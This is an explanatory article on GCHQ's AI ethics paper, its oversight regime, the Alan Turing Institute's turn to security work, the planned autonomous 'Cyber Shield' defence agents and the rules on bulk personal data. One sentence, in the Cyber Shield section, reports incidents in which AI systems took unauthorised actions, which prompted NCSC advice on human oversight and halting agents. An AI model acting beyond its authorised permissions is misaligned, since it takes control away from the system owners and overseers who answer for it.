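# GCHQ and artificial intelligence: the 2021 ethics paper and national security AI

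## GCHQ, its legal powers and its research partners

Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) is the United Kingdom's signals intelligence and cyber security agency. It collects and analyses communications and other electronic signals for the government, and it helps the rest of the country secure its own systems. Its headquarters are in Cheltenham, and it has offices in London and Manchester. Its wartime predecessors at Bletchley Park took delivery of Colossus, an early digital computer, in January 1944. In *Pioneering a New National Security* (2021), the agency explained how it planned to use artificial intelligence (AI) and what ethical rules it would follow. The paper also gives GCHQ's own account of its work and the controls on it.

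### What GCHQ does

The *Intelligence Services Act 1994* gives GCHQ an intelligence role and a protective role. In its intelligence role, GCHQ may monitor "electromagnetic, acoustic and other emissions" and the equipment that produces them, and obtain information from these and from encrypted material. This wording covers radio transmissions and the light in fibre-optic cables. GCHQ may also interfere with emissions and equipment, which includes hacking, and Parliament later added the power to "make use of" them.

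GCHQ's protective job is to advise and assist on matters such as cryptography and information security. In 1994 this help was for the armed forces, government departments and any organisation the Prime Minister specified. Today the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, manages major cyber incidents and advises everyone from operators of critical services to small firms and private citizens.

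GCHQ is one of the UK's three national intelligence agencies. MI5 (the Security Service) counters threats such as terrorism and espionage inside the UK, and MI6 (the Secret Intelligence Service) gathers intelligence abroad, chiefly from human sources. GCHQ gathers intelligence from signals and data, and other bodies often act on what it finds. It helps MI5 and the police disrupt terrorist plots, and works with the National Crime Agency and the tax authority on cyber crime, child sexual abuse and people trafficking. Some of its staff deploy with military units, and GCHQ says nearly 300 have received campaign medals for Iraq and Afghanistan. The National Security Council, which the Prime Minister chairs, and the Joint Intelligence Committee set its priorities.

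### Purposes, warrants and oversight

The Intelligence Services Act 1994 allows GCHQ to use its intelligence powers only in the interests of national security, for the country's economic well-being, or to help prevent and detect serious crime. The economic purpose must relate to the actions or intentions of people outside the British Islands. These restrictions apply only to intelligence work, so the NCSC does not have to satisfy them before advising a hospital on how to secure its network.

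Even for a lawful purpose, GCHQ needs a warrant to intercept communications under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, which also governs hacking and the use of bulk data. The agency applies to a Secretary of State, one of the government's senior ministers. If the minister agrees, a Judicial Commissioner, a serving or former senior judge who is independent of the government, must also approve the warrant before it takes effect, except in urgent cases.

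The warrant must pass tests of necessity and proportionality. Interception is necessary if it serves one of a limited set of grounds, such as national security or countering serious crime. It is proportionate if no less intrusive method would achieve the aim and the need for the result outweighs the effect on people's privacy and other rights. For example, to stop an attack, investigators may need to know where a suspect will be on a certain day, but reading a year of the family's messages would be disproportionate if the location of one phone would be enough. GCHQ's analysts apply versions of the same tests to their own work under an existing warrant.

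These ideas are easiest to follow when the agency already knows whom it wants to watch. In bulk interception, GCHQ instead collects communications in large volume and then selects from them, so it inevitably collects those of people it has no reason to suspect. It still needs a warrant, but judging proportionality is harder because it means weighing a small intrusion on very many people against what analysts may find later.

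Under the 2016 Act, an intelligence service retains a bulk personal dataset when it obtains information that includes personal data about a number of individuals, most of whom are not of interest to it and are unlikely to become so. It must also have kept the information for its own work after any initial examination, and hold it electronically or intend to. A telephone directory could qualify, and so could a file of travel records, although the travel records reveal much more about the people in them. In 2024, Parliament eased the rules for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy.

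Several bodies check how GCHQ uses these powers. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) inspects their use and audits the agency's written assessments of necessity and proportionality, with help from a panel of technology experts. The Intelligence and Security Committee, which the 1994 Act set up to scrutinise all three agencies, examines policy, spending and operations on behalf of Parliament. Anyone who believes an agency has used covert techniques against them unlawfully can take a case to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. The Information Commissioner's Office oversees compliance with data protection law.

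IPCO probably matters most for AI, because its inspectors can at least ask to see the paperwork. People can hardly complain to a tribunal about an analysis they never learn of, and a parliamentary committee cannot review many individual assessments. GCHQ quotes Joe Cannataci, then the United Nations special rapporteur on privacy, who in 2018 placed British controls among the most rigorous in the world. He was referring to legislation and codes of practice, though, and how well they work depends on what inspectors can see and understand.

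According to GCHQ, the 2016 Act aimed to be "technology neutral". Its safeguards apply to the data and the intrusion, whatever tool an analyst uses. How the law applies to an AI system therefore depends on what data goes into it, and when.

### Training a model and using it

Machine learning, the method behind most current AI, lets software work out a rule from examples instead of having a programmer write it. To build a filter for malicious email, for example, a developer starts with training data: thousands of messages that specialists have labelled as harmful or harmless. The software repeatedly predicts the messages' labels, compares its predictions with the correct labels and adjusts its internal settings to reduce the error. The result is a model, a fixed procedure that turns a new message into a prediction. The developer then tests the model on labelled messages it has not processed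 before, because a model can do well on its training data but badly on new messages. The filter is used on live email, which has no labels, only if the model passes this test. Some methods need no labels. For instance, software can learn the usual pattern of activity on a network and flag departures from it for a human to review.

Personal data can enter this process at two points, and the case for using it is different at each. In training, GCHQ might use intercepted messages from many people of no intelligence interest to build a tool whose value is still uncertain. In operational use, it runs the finished model over a particular dataset to answer a particular intelligence need. Either use could be justified without the other. GCHQ says that it therefore assesses necessity and proportionality both when it considers operational data for training and testing and when it applies the software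 to operational datasets, and that IPCO can audit both assessments. The agency describes training data as "baked in" to the model, so a set of messages can go on shaping results long after the developers have finished with it.

### The Alan Turing Institute

Most British investment in AI comes from the private sector, and GCHQ has sought expertise well beyond its own staff. Its best-known research partner is the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. GCHQ says it supported the institute's creation in 2015 but gives no details. *Alan Turing*, a University of Cambridge announcement from the time of the launch, lists the founders as five universities (Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, UCL and Warwick) and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funding body. The government was to provide £42 million over five years, the universities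 £25 million and the Lloyd's Register Foundation £10 million. The announcement includes GCHQ as a research partner but lists no financial contribution from it.

The terms of that partnership were modest. In August of that year GCHQ (2015) described an agreement in principle to cooperate on training and on research into data analysis methods for "open access and commercial environments", work that academics could discuss in public. In June 2017 the institute announced a more explicitly military and intelligence programme with GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence. Research Professional News' *Turing Institute announces defence and security partnership* (2017) lists the programme's subjects as data-science methods, intelligent data systems, the security of cyberspace, and data privacy and trust.

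By 2021 GCHQ described itself as a strategic partner of the institute, and the two were working on a research plan for AI in cyber defence. GCHQ also drew on the institute's 2019 guide to AI ethics in the public sector for its own rules. The institute houses the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), a security policy research centre that has studied how far machine analysis intrudes on privacy. The institute has therefore provided GCHQ with both technical methods and outside advice on its conduct, and the advisory role depends more on the institute's independence.

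That independence came into question in July 2025, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to the institute to demand a change of strategy. The science minister, Lord Vallance, summarised the letter in a parliamentary answer that September (Parallel Parliament, *Alan Turing Institute*, 2025). He said the government wanted the institute to give up its broad portfolio of projects and concentrate on national security, defence and "sovereign capability", or technology under national control. The institute largely agreed. In its reply, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure*, it promised to do more defence work but also to continue working on health and the environment where this suited the government's missions and the institute's own private and philanthropic funders.

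Jean Innes, chief executive of the Alan Turing Institute since 2023, announced on 4 September 2025 that she would step down. Her announcement followed widespread discontent among the staff, which The Guardian's *Head of UK’s beleaguered Alan Turing Institute resigns* (2025) called a revolt. Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025) quotes her as saying it was the "right time for new leadership".

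Critics of the new direction feared that it would squeeze out other research. Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* describes a staff meeting after the resignation. The institute's leaders reportedly said first that health and environment projects might continue with money from outside government, but later that the institute had to focus on the government's priorities. They allegedly added that ministers had no interest in digital society and policy. If this second-hand account is right, GCHQ would also lose out, because it took its ethical guidance from this kind of research on technology and society. Ministers continued to call the institute independent.

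The programme the institute announced in October 2025 was less drastic than the critics had feared. Its security mission, according to Think Digital Partners' *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities* (2025), was to build AI tools that protect energy, transport and utilities from cyberattack. Blythe Crawford, a former air commodore who had recently commanded the UK's Air and Space Warfare Centre, was to advise the board on supporting defence and intelligence. The plan kept environmental forecasting, which was now also presented as part of sovereign capability.

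In April 2026, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that includes EPSRC, was more critical. Its *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* found clear evidence of scientific excellence, but concluded that strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory". The reviewers recommended a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core. They also wanted the institute to restore external scientific advice and scrutiny, and its academic critics could agree with them on that. UKRI called the review independent, although one of its councils had co-founded the institute and UKRI is funded by the government that had asked for the change. UKRI told the institute to produce a plan by September 2026 for independent assessment.

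George Williamson, the institute's new chief executive, had run His Majesty's Government Communications Centre, which develops specialist tools for national security at Hanslope Park near Milton Keynes. His successor there took over on 11 May. *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off, says Turing head* (Stan, 2026) reported that Williamson intended to focus the institute mainly on national resilience, including defending critical systems and detecting state-backed disinformation. Williamson argued that Britain should have some AI that it can use without anyone's permission, after the United States temporarily blocked foreign access to the AI company Anthropic's strongest models in June. He conceded that the institute could not match the budgets of the large AI companies and proposed smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups.

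By the end of November, reviewers saw "positive progress" on value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (2026), after a period in which some people had called for the institute's closure. This finding falls short of success, and it concerns the taxpayer's return more than the quality of the research or its independence. The institute that GCHQ partnered with in 2015 was a general institute for data science with a limited agreement on open methods, but by late 2026 it had security at the centre of its mission and a security engineer at its head. That should make joint technical work easier, but it is much less clear whether the institute can still give the agency detached advice on ethics.

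### The Manchester research centre

GCHQ also has research links in the north-west of England. N8 Research Partnership's *The North West Partnership for Security and Trust* describes a partnership between the agency and Lancaster, Manchester, Manchester Metropolitan and Salford universities for research and training on difficult technology and security problems. In November 2026 GCHQ launched the Centre for Human-AI Research and Technology with universities in Greater Manchester. Its researchers will study how people and AI systems can work together, in national security and in working life generally, according to the University of Manchester's *GCHQ and Greater Manchester universities launch major new human-AI research centre*.

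Analysts' trust in software matters to GCHQ's plans because the agency favours what it calls augmented intelligence, in which software gathers and flags material and a human analyst makes the decision. This safeguard depends on the analyst's willingness to disagree with the software. Analysts may barely check a system's output after it has been right a hundred times, or ignore an important warning if they distrust it.

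## The 2021 ethics paper and what became of its promises

### The RUSI study

Before GCHQ wrote its own rules, it took outside advice on how to divide work between analysts and software. It commissioned a study from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London, which published the results in April 2020. For *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security*, Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva (2020) drew mainly on confidential interviews and focus groups with people who work in national security. They also consulted police, companies, academics, lawyers and civil society groups, and reviewed published research. In consultation with the project's partners, they left out or "sanitised" some sensitive material, which they wrote did not affect their conclusions. Outsiders cannot check that, but the study does not read as promotion for AI.

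Babuta and colleagues expected the most immediate gains in office work. Software could also help with compliance, for instance by searching an agency's database logs for signs of improper use. In cyber security, AI could respond to unusual network activity faster than a person could. In intelligence analysis, it could transcribe and translate intercepted speech, identify speakers, summarise hours of video and filter the results of bulk collection. Agencies might also use it to look for revealing patterns in data about one person, which Babuta and colleagues call behavioural analytics.

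The researchers doubted that behavioural analytics could predict what an individual would do, and concluded that trying to do so, for example to assess terrorism risk, was "neither feasible nor desirable". Studies since the 1950s have typically found statistical forecasts more accurate than unstructured expert judgement, but these are average results over many cases and a poor guide to one person. Babuta and colleagues also cited a large collaborative project in which machine learning, applied to rich data about people's lives, predicted how those lives would turn out only slightly better than a simple benchmark. Terrorism is even harder to predict because attacks are rare, so a model has few past cases to learn from, and the attackers in those cases differ widely in background, behaviour and motive.

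They recommended augmented intelligence instead, in which software flags material and a person decides what it means. The Metropolitan Police commissioner, Cressida Dick, already supported the idea, as did staff at Palantir, which had a commercial interest in it because the company sells data analysis software to governments. Babuta and colleagues saw two dangers. Analysts might defer to the software, so that officially human decisions became automatic in practice. The software might also screen out an unusual detail because it had not mattered in past cases, even though it mattered in the present one.

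The study listed 19 examples of AI guidance and principles, from bodies including the OECD and Google, but found that few gave staff practical instructions. The researchers warned that without clear limits, officers might have to settle ethical questions alone, or agencies might avoid useful tools for fear of overstepping. They called for guidance specific to national security and suggested that it could build on Algocare, a framework British police chiefs had adopted for assessing algorithms.

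### What GCHQ promised

GCHQ took up much of this advice in its February 2021 ethics paper, which defined AI as software that learns to find "complex patterns in data". The paper's history of AI describes how Donald Michie, who had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, built a system from 304 matchboxes in 1960 that learned to play noughts and crosses. Each box stood for one position on the board and held coloured beads for the possible moves. More beads of a colour meant a higher estimated chance that the move would lead to a win. The system's play improved as the number of beads changed with experience.

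This definition suits software that only makes predictions. It is less suited to software that also acts on them, which GCHQ did not expect to see much of in 2021. GCHQ wrote that current AI could tackle only "very limited, tightly-defined problems", and only with human support. It called computers with general intelligence, such as HAL in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, "the stuff of science fiction". Babuta and colleagues had also thought general AI was many decades away, if it was possible at all.

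GCHQ gave four examples of how it might use AI:

- **Cyber threats:** software could recognise malicious programs by their behaviour, trace them to their source and speed up the discovery of weaknesses in other software.
- **Child sexual abuse:** it could look for signs of grooming in chat rooms, connect an offender's disguised accounts and analyse seized images, which would spare analysts from seeing some of them.
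- **Trafficking:** it could map criminal networks, follow chains of payments and predict the delivery of illegal cargoes.
- **Foreign disinformation:** it could check claims against trusted sources, detect faked video and find the "troll farms" behind false accounts, so that online operations could counter them.

Most of these descriptions use the word "could", so they are poor evidence of what GCHQ was doing at the time. Some of the uses described also need more accurate software than others. A company may lose some time if a malicious program is misidentified, but an error in recognising grooming may place an innocent person under suspicion of a terrible crime. GCHQ noted that most specialists advise great caution in using AI to analyse individual behaviour.

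The paper discusses the ethical problems under four headings: fairness, empowerment, transparency and accountability, and privacy. Under fairness, GCHQ explained that bias can come from skewed training data, or from the designer's choice of what to include or what goal to set. Speech and face recognition systems, for example, had failed to work properly for large parts of society. GCHQ promised to be able to show that it had taken steps to minimise bias and had checked its models' outputs for discrimination. It did not say who would see this evidence, or how much bias would be enough to stop a project.

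The promises on transparency were more practical. GCHQ accepted that people cannot always work out how a deep learning system, which passes data through many layers of artificial neurons, reached its answer. It therefore promised to test whether each method was valid and reliable, and to provide displays that would let non-technical staff understand the margin of error. Analysts were to treat a system's conclusions about a person as one part of the evidence. GCHQ also promised to record a plan for the whole life of each system, because a malware detector that worked several years ago may miss today's malware. On privacy, it mostly restated the legal tests of necessity and proportionality.

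Empowerment covered staff training and the division of work between people and machines. GCHQ promised AI education for all staff, with extra support for senior leaders. It also planned to recruit from a wider range of backgrounds, partly because a team drawn from one social group is less likely to notice discrimination. Staff would be able to refer new or difficult uses of AI upwards for review. They could already consult an ethics counsellor, a senior civil servant whose post GCHQ had created in 2014.

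GCHQ planned to bring these plans together in an AI Ethical Code of Practice, which it said would be an internal policy with standards for software developers and guidance on how to meet them. This was close to what the RUSI researchers had asked for. But GCHQ did not promise to publish the code, and it set no dates or measurable targets for the rest of its plans. Outsiders can most easily check a commitment in its list of values, to "explain publicly how and why we use AI" while protecting its genuine secrets.

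### Human review and false alarms

In the paper's summary, GCHQ presented augmented intelligence as the general aim of its work on AI. In the main text, it applied the approach more specifically to predictions about individuals, their behaviour and their motives, and said it expected its methods to "resemble" the model RUSI had described. One reason it gave for human review was that the software was "not yet sophisticated enough" to make independent decisions. Better software would weaken that argument, but someone would still need to be accountable.

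GCHQ made an exception for work that has to happen at machine speed. A cyber defence system may need to block an attack almost instantly, and GCHQ observed that few analysts would want a firewall to wait for someone to confirm its decision. This is sensible, because wrongly blocking a connection causes an inconvenience and staff can usually undo it, while waiting may let the attacker in.

The case for having humans review predictions about people is mainly arithmetic. In an invented example, an agency searches a population of 60 million for 6,000 real targets, using software that is right 99% of the time, both about targets and about everyone else. The software correctly flags 5,940 targets and misses 60, but it also wrongly flags 599,940 of the other 59,994,000 people. Only about 1% of the 605,880 people it flags are real targets.

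No agency should act on such a list without checking it. At ten minutes per flagged person, checking would take about 101,000 hours, a year's full-time work for more than 60 people. The work would also dull the reviewers' attention, because an analyst who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right 99% of the time. For half the flags to be correct, the software could be wrong about only one in roughly 10,000 people who were not targets. That accuracy would be very hard to reach in a model of terrorism, because there are so few past cases to train it on.

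The same software is much more useful on a smaller group. Suppose analysts use it on 6,000 people who already have some link to an investigation, 600 of whom are targets. It produces 594 correct flags and 54 false alarms, so about 92% of the flags are right. Whether human review works therefore depends heavily on what data analysts search and why, and also on what they see on the screen. GCHQ's promise to show margins of error would mean little if the display showed "99% accurate" when only one flag in a hundred was correct.

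### The human rights objection

Soon after the paper came out, critics writing for about:intel, an online forum on intelligence and surveillance, praised GCHQ for publishing it but found its ethics vague. They pointed to its description of fairness as a sense of equity that everyone knows but would struggle to define. They argued that ethics can help people think about AI but does not establish what counts as harm or provide a remedy, whereas human rights law does both and has decades of court decisions behind it. They wanted GCHQ to use human rights law as its framework and to assess each AI tool's effect on every relevant right. They also objected that the paper treats discrimination mainly as an ethical problem.

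GCHQ had anticipated part of this in the paper, writing that the *Human Rights Act 1998* underpins all the legislation that governs its work and that independent inspectors audit its reasoning. On this view, the ethics supplements duties that already bind the agency. This fairly answers anyone who thinks GCHQ meant to replace law with good intentions, but it does less to explain how developers should turn a general legal duty into a decision about a particular model.

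The critics also worried about GCHQ's test of necessity, which depends on whether analysts have a reasonable prospect of getting the information another way. Human rights law requires a measure to be "necessary in a democratic society", which is a harder test to pass. A tool might be the only way to learn something and still be unacceptable. This objection is only partly convincing, because GCHQ's separate test of proportionality could rule out such a tool. But GCHQ describes proportionality as a balance between intrusion and the value of the intelligence, and it is less clear how that balance would include the harm to people who avoid a lawful protest because they fear software will mark them as suspicious.

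The critics acknowledged that human rights law would not settle everything either. It does not specify how many false alarms are acceptable from a grooming detector. Someone has to choose that number, and GCHQ's code of practice was the natural place to explain how.

### Cyber defence by AI agents

In 2021, GCHQ had written mostly about software that finds patterns for people to act on. By 2026 it was planning for agentic AI, meaning AI agents that carry out tasks of many steps with little human supervision. The agency's director, Anne Keast-Butler, gave its first annual lecture at Bletchley Park on 27 May 2026, published in full in ThePrint's *Russia scaling up ‘hybrid activity’ against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace* (2026). She said that GCHQ had developed a blueprint for a national defence system that would "hardwire cutting-edge agentic AI into machine speed cyber defence". Her examples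 of recent change included "increasingly sophisticated agents, and greater system autonomy".

Keast-Butler gave few details of the blueprint, and GCHQ had not answered questions from the technology news site The Stack by the time the site published its report. Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years* reported the planned timescale. On 7 July the NCSC gave more detail about the project, now called Cyber Shield, but no timetable. According to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, Cyber Shield would pair "red" agents, which probe a system for weaknesses, with "blue" agents, which defend it in real time. The agents would work across government networks and critical infrastructure, under the control of the organisations that own the systems.

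The NCSC already scans British networks automatically in some form, but software that fixes weaknesses entirely by itself does not yet exist for the project and will need more research. The agents would first identify weaknesses and threats and later make automated repairs, according to Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input*. Computer Weekly reported in July that the agents could defend systems "without necessarily needing human intervention", within limits set by the owners, government bodies or regulators.

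The plan follows the reasoning behind the 2021 exception. If attackers can find a weakness in minutes, a defence that has to wait for staff to come to work is not much use. But the plan widens the exception considerably. The firewall in GCHQ's example only decides whether to block or allow traffic, while an agent might investigate a fault, choose a repair and change a live system. A mistaken repair could cut a hospital off from its records. Responsibility also shifts, because the person who sets the agent's limits may work for the hospital or a power company and have no access to GCHQ's training or ethics counsellor.

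The NCSC seems aware of the difficulty. In its blog post *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), Dave Chismon warned that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. He quoted the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive ones political. An attacker can try a method and see whether it works, but a defender needs the owner's agreement before changing a system that people rely on. Graham Turner reported for the news site DIGIT that the NCSC has also published interim advice for organisations that use agents, which includes human oversight and the ability to halt an agent quickly. The NCSC issued the advice after several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions. Cyber Shield should meet at least the same standard.

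Cyber Shield does not break GCHQ's promise about human review of predictions about people, because its agents are meant to protect networks. The lecture leaves more doubt about intelligence work. Keast-Butler said that GCHQ was embedding frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, deeper into its operations "responsibly and ethically". It was using them to improve algorithms, translate foreign languages and "find needles in haystacks" faster. The last of these is the kind of task in the false-alarm example. She did not mention human review or the 2021 paper, though she repeated its phrase about a diverse "mix of minds". Omitting them from a short public lecture is weak evidence that GCHQ has dropped a safeguard. But the lecture was a good opportunity to explain how the agency uses AI, as GCHQ had promised to do, and she offered little beyond the assurance that it was acting responsibly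 and ethically.

Keast-Butler also announced new partnerships with frontier AI laboratories, without naming them. GCHQ already expected in 2021 to combine commercial products with its own expertise, so working with companies is consistent with the paper. But the new models make some of the paper's promises harder to keep. GCHQ had warned that a model can be very hard to understand without knowing its training data, and had traced unfairness partly to the choice of that data. When an outside company trains the model, GCHQ does not choose the data and may not know everything in it. It can still test the model's results on its own tasks, for example by checking whether translations are less reliable for some dialects than others, and keep an analyst responsible for what happens next.

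## Machine analysis of bulk personal data

British intelligence agencies used software to sort large datasets long before GCHQ published its ethics paper. The barrister and peer David Anderson (2023), in *Independent review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, reported that they had for many years used machine learning to translate languages, process audio and pick out items of interest. He wrote the review for the government after classified briefings from all three agencies. The agencies had relied on bulk personal datasets in one form or another for more than a century, but the Intelligence and Security Committee was the first to acknowledge this officially, in March 2015. The datasets included travel, financial and passport records.

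Anderson's clearest example of AI comes from GCHQ. Its researchers used bulk personal datasets to build a search model, then ran it on other data the agency held under warrant. The model searches for key words in English and a foreign language at the same time, so analysts can find relevant documents in languages they do not know. The people in the training data may have no connection with the people in the documents. Anderson wrote that agencies building such models are using the structure of the whole dataset to make a tool, rather than looking for individual records.

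### Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom

In May 2021, three months after GCHQ's paper, the European Court of Human Rights gave its most important ruling on British bulk interception. Campaign groups, journalists and others had brought the case after Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, leaked documents about surveillance in 2013.

The court described bulk interception as a gradual process. An agency first collects communications and discards some of them. Computers then search the rest with selectors, which may be as simple as an email address or combine several conditions. Analysts examine the matches. Finally, the agency keeps and uses the results, and may share them.

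Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, applies at every stage, but the court held that the intrusion grows from one stage to the next. Collecting a message and discarding it immediately is not a particularly significant interference. Storing private data is an interference even if only a computer can make sense of it, and automatic processing increases the need for safeguards. That need is greatest at the end, when an analyst reads someone's messages or studies information about a particular person.

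The court accepted that a state may intercept in bulk, but found the UK's safeguards inadequate. A minister had authorised the warrants without independent approval. Warrant applications did not have to describe the categories of selectors, and staff could use selectors linked to a particular person without prior internal authorisation. These findings concerned the law before the 2016 Act, which introduced independent approval.

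Training a model does not fit neatly into the court's stages. Software may process millions of stored messages to build a translation tool without an analyst ever opening one. By the court's reasoning this is still an interference, but the court did not say how serious it is.

### The agencies' complaint

Under the 2016 Act, an agency generally needed a warrant to keep or examine any bulk personal dataset, even one that anyone could download. The agencies told Anderson that the system was too slow. At MI5, the median time to get a new warrant between 2018 and 2023 was more than three months. Staff often had to search a dataset for sensitive material such as health records before they could decide which kind of warrant to request. Such a search is manageable with a tidy database but may be impossible with billions of web pages, which companies and universities routinely use to train language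 models.

The delay especially affected AI developers, who work by trial and error, swapping datasets to see which gives better results. The agencies had to wait for permission to use common datasets that their commercial partners could use immediately. Anderson heard that data scientists were baffled to spend months obtaining warrants for standard open-source training data. He also warned that delays might encourage agencies to train models on too little data. This is probably the best argument for the change, because a model trained on a small or unrepresentative dataset is more likely to treat some groups unfairly.

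The civil liberties groups Liberty and Privacy International opposed any weakening of the safeguards, which they already thought inadequate. Privacy International told Anderson that no technological change since 2016 had prevented the rules from working. The agencies themselves also caused some of the delay. MI5 hoped to halve the time by simplifying its administration, without any new law.

Anderson supported lighter rules for datasets in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy. He thought the change fairly minor, since MI5 and MI6 estimated that it would cover about 20% of their existing datasets, and GCHQ estimated about 8% of its own. Those shares could rise, because easier rules would encourage the agencies to keep more such data. The agencies had originally wanted to approve these datasets themselves, but Anderson insisted on approval by a Judicial Commissioner,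 arguing that an agency would always have an interest in putting a dataset in the less protected group.

### The 2024 rules

Parliament created the lighter system in the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024*, and the relevant section came into force on 14 October 2024. The government's explanatory notes to the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* justify it on the basis that the old safeguards went further than the European Convention requires for some datasets. A dataset qualifies if its nature is such that the people in it "could have no, or only a low, reasonable expectation of privacy". The agency must consider all the circumstances, and in particular:

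- the nature of the data;
- how far the people concerned have made it public or agreed to its publication;
- how far any publication was under editorial control or followed professional standards;
- how widely known the data is, if it is in the public domain;
- how far others have already used it in the public domain.

No single factor decides the matter. Anderson had explained why with the example of hackers who steal very personal records and post them on an obscure part of the dark web. The records are now technically public, but the people they concern never agreed to this, no editor was involved and few people know where to find them. It would be unfair to let the agencies treat such records like a newspaper archive.

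The head of the agency, or an official acting for them, can authorise a single dataset or a whole category. The judge's part depends on the type of authorisation:

| Type of authorisation | Judicial Commissioner's role | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Category of datasets | Must approve it first | 12 months, renewable |
| Single dataset outside an approved category | Must approve it first | 12 months, renewable |
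| Single dataset within an approved category | No approval needed | 12 months, renewable |
| Urgent authorisation of a single dataset | Must decide by the third working day after the grant | Until the fifth working day after the grant, unless renewed |

No minister signs any of these authorisations, although Anderson had recommended that a Secretary of State authorise the categories so that a politician would be accountable for them. Under the Act, the minister approves the arrangements for storing the data and receives an annual report from each agency. The minister must also report to the Intelligence and Security Committee on the categories.

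The judge decides only whether the dataset, or every dataset in the category, belongs under the lighter rules. The agency decides for itself whether keeping the data is necessary and proportionate. The lighter rules also make necessity easier to show, because the data need only be necessary for "any function" of the agency. An ordinary warrant for a bulk personal dataset must serve national security, the fight against serious crime, or economic interests that bear on national security.

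If officials come to believe that part of a dataset is more private than they first thought, they must stop work on that part as soon as reasonably practicable. They then have a limited time to decide whether to seek an ordinary warrant for it.

A published company register is an easy case. Suppose it lists directors' names, appointments and addresses for official letters. The information is about their business roles, and they know it is public. Their consent means less because the law requires them to appear in the register, but an official body publishes it to a set standard, and banks and journalists use it constantly. Anderson named company registry data as a typical example of data that should qualify. If an agency added the directors' home addresses from another source, it would have to assess the expanded dataset afresh.

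Scraped social media posts are much harder to assess. Suppose a contractor copies 50 million posts from public accounts. The users published the posts themselves, which favours the lighter rules. But some posts reveal illnesses, political views or sexual orientation, and others describe friends and children who never agreed to publication. No editor checked the posts, and perhaps only forty people saw a particular one, even if the social network is famous. Companies may already have trained commercial models on the same collection, which would help the agency's case even if the users did not know.

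The whole collection should probably fail the test, but a selection of posts by companies and elected politicians might pass. User-generated material may also qualify, since Anderson's examples of likely qualifying data include content from video-sharing platforms. An agency that wanted the whole collection would have to apply for an ordinary warrant.

The listed factors do not include what the agency intends to do with the data. Anderson thought this might be relevant, but the agencies did not give him a developed argument about it. A judge could consider the intended use among "all the circumstances". Otherwise, the difference between training a translation tool and compiling a profile of every user matters mainly when the agency itself assesses proportionality.

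### Does a machine's reading intrude?

That assessment depends partly on whether software can invade someone's privacy when no human sees the data. Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023) examined this question for CETaS in *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI*. They reviewed the law and held interviews and focus groups with 14 people from government agencies, law enforcement and legal practice. Participants also worked through three fictional scenarios. The researchers acknowledged that the sample was small and included relatively few academics or people without operational experience.

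One of Janjeva and colleagues' main examples is a Mr Bridges's legal challenge to South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition in public places. In 2020, the Court of Appeal held that the effect on his privacy was negligible and that scanning many other people did not give it more weight, writing that this was "not a question of simple multiplication". Bridges won his appeal on other grounds. Janjeva and colleagues interpret the judgment to mean that the system materially intrudes on someone's privacy only if it flags them as a possible match and an officer then reviews the result.

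Critics reply that such a system puts a large part of the population under surveillance, and that intrusions that seem negligible individually may add up to a disproportionate one. Janjeva and colleagues treated this as an open debate, but noted that the 2016 Act gives bulk personal datasets special treatment because they contain so many people of no intelligence interest.

*Big Brother Watch* supports a position between these two, in which automatic processing counts as an intrusion but examination by an analyst counts for more. However, human examination is a poor dividing line for newer software. If a program searches a million people's messages for one phone number and finds it in three, the agency gains no new information about anyone else. If the program instead scores every sender for sympathy with an extremist group, the agency holds a new and possibly false claim about each of them,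 even though no analyst has read their messages.

Janjeva and colleagues proposed questions for officials to ask about any automated analysis, covering six subjects, which were the datasets, the results, human inspection, the design of the tool, data management, and timelines and resources. They also recommended tracking the combined intrusion of systems that feed into one another. For example, a transcription tool may seem harmless on its own, but less so if another program summarises its transcripts and a third ranks the speakers.

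The researchers thought agencies should consider tools that intrude more at first but less in the long run. GCHQ's bilingual search model might be an example, if it lets analysts open fewer irrelevant documents. But the people whose data trained the model may not be the ones who benefit. The researchers said someone would also need a way to measure the future reduction in intrusion.

IPCO's technology advisers had already worked on measuring intrusion, holding a conference on privacy metrics in November 2018 and producing a paper on the subject in October 2021. According to Computer Weekly, Muffy Calder, a computer scientist and co-author of the CETaS report, chairs the six-member panel. Another member, John Davies, worked on Anderson's review. Few people have both technical knowledge and security clearance, so some overlap is hard to avoid, but it means the same small group helped to shape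 the law, the research and the oversight.

A later CETaS study, launched in 2025, examined public attitudes through a Savanta poll of 3,554 adults and a 33-person citizens' panel, according to Computer Weekly's *AI in national security raises proportionality and privacy concerns*. More people supported than opposed a national security agency processing data, even identifiable medical records. Respondents were more comfortable with agencies analysing public social media posts than private messages. But only one in ten supported the use of predictive tools, and panel members worried about accuracy and fairness.

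The public seems to care about the purpose of the analysis as well as the sensitivity of the data. The poll is a weak guide to informed opinion, however, because 61% of respondents said they understood the agencies' work only slightly or not at all, and 7% said they understood it a lot. Respondents also opposed agencies sharing personal data with commercial organisations, yet part of the case for the 2024 change was that it would make it easier to develop AI with companies.

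Marion Oswald, who worked on both CETaS studies, said at the launch that collecting data without consent is always intrusive, even if the analysis is automated and nobody sees the data.

### Privacy International's criticism

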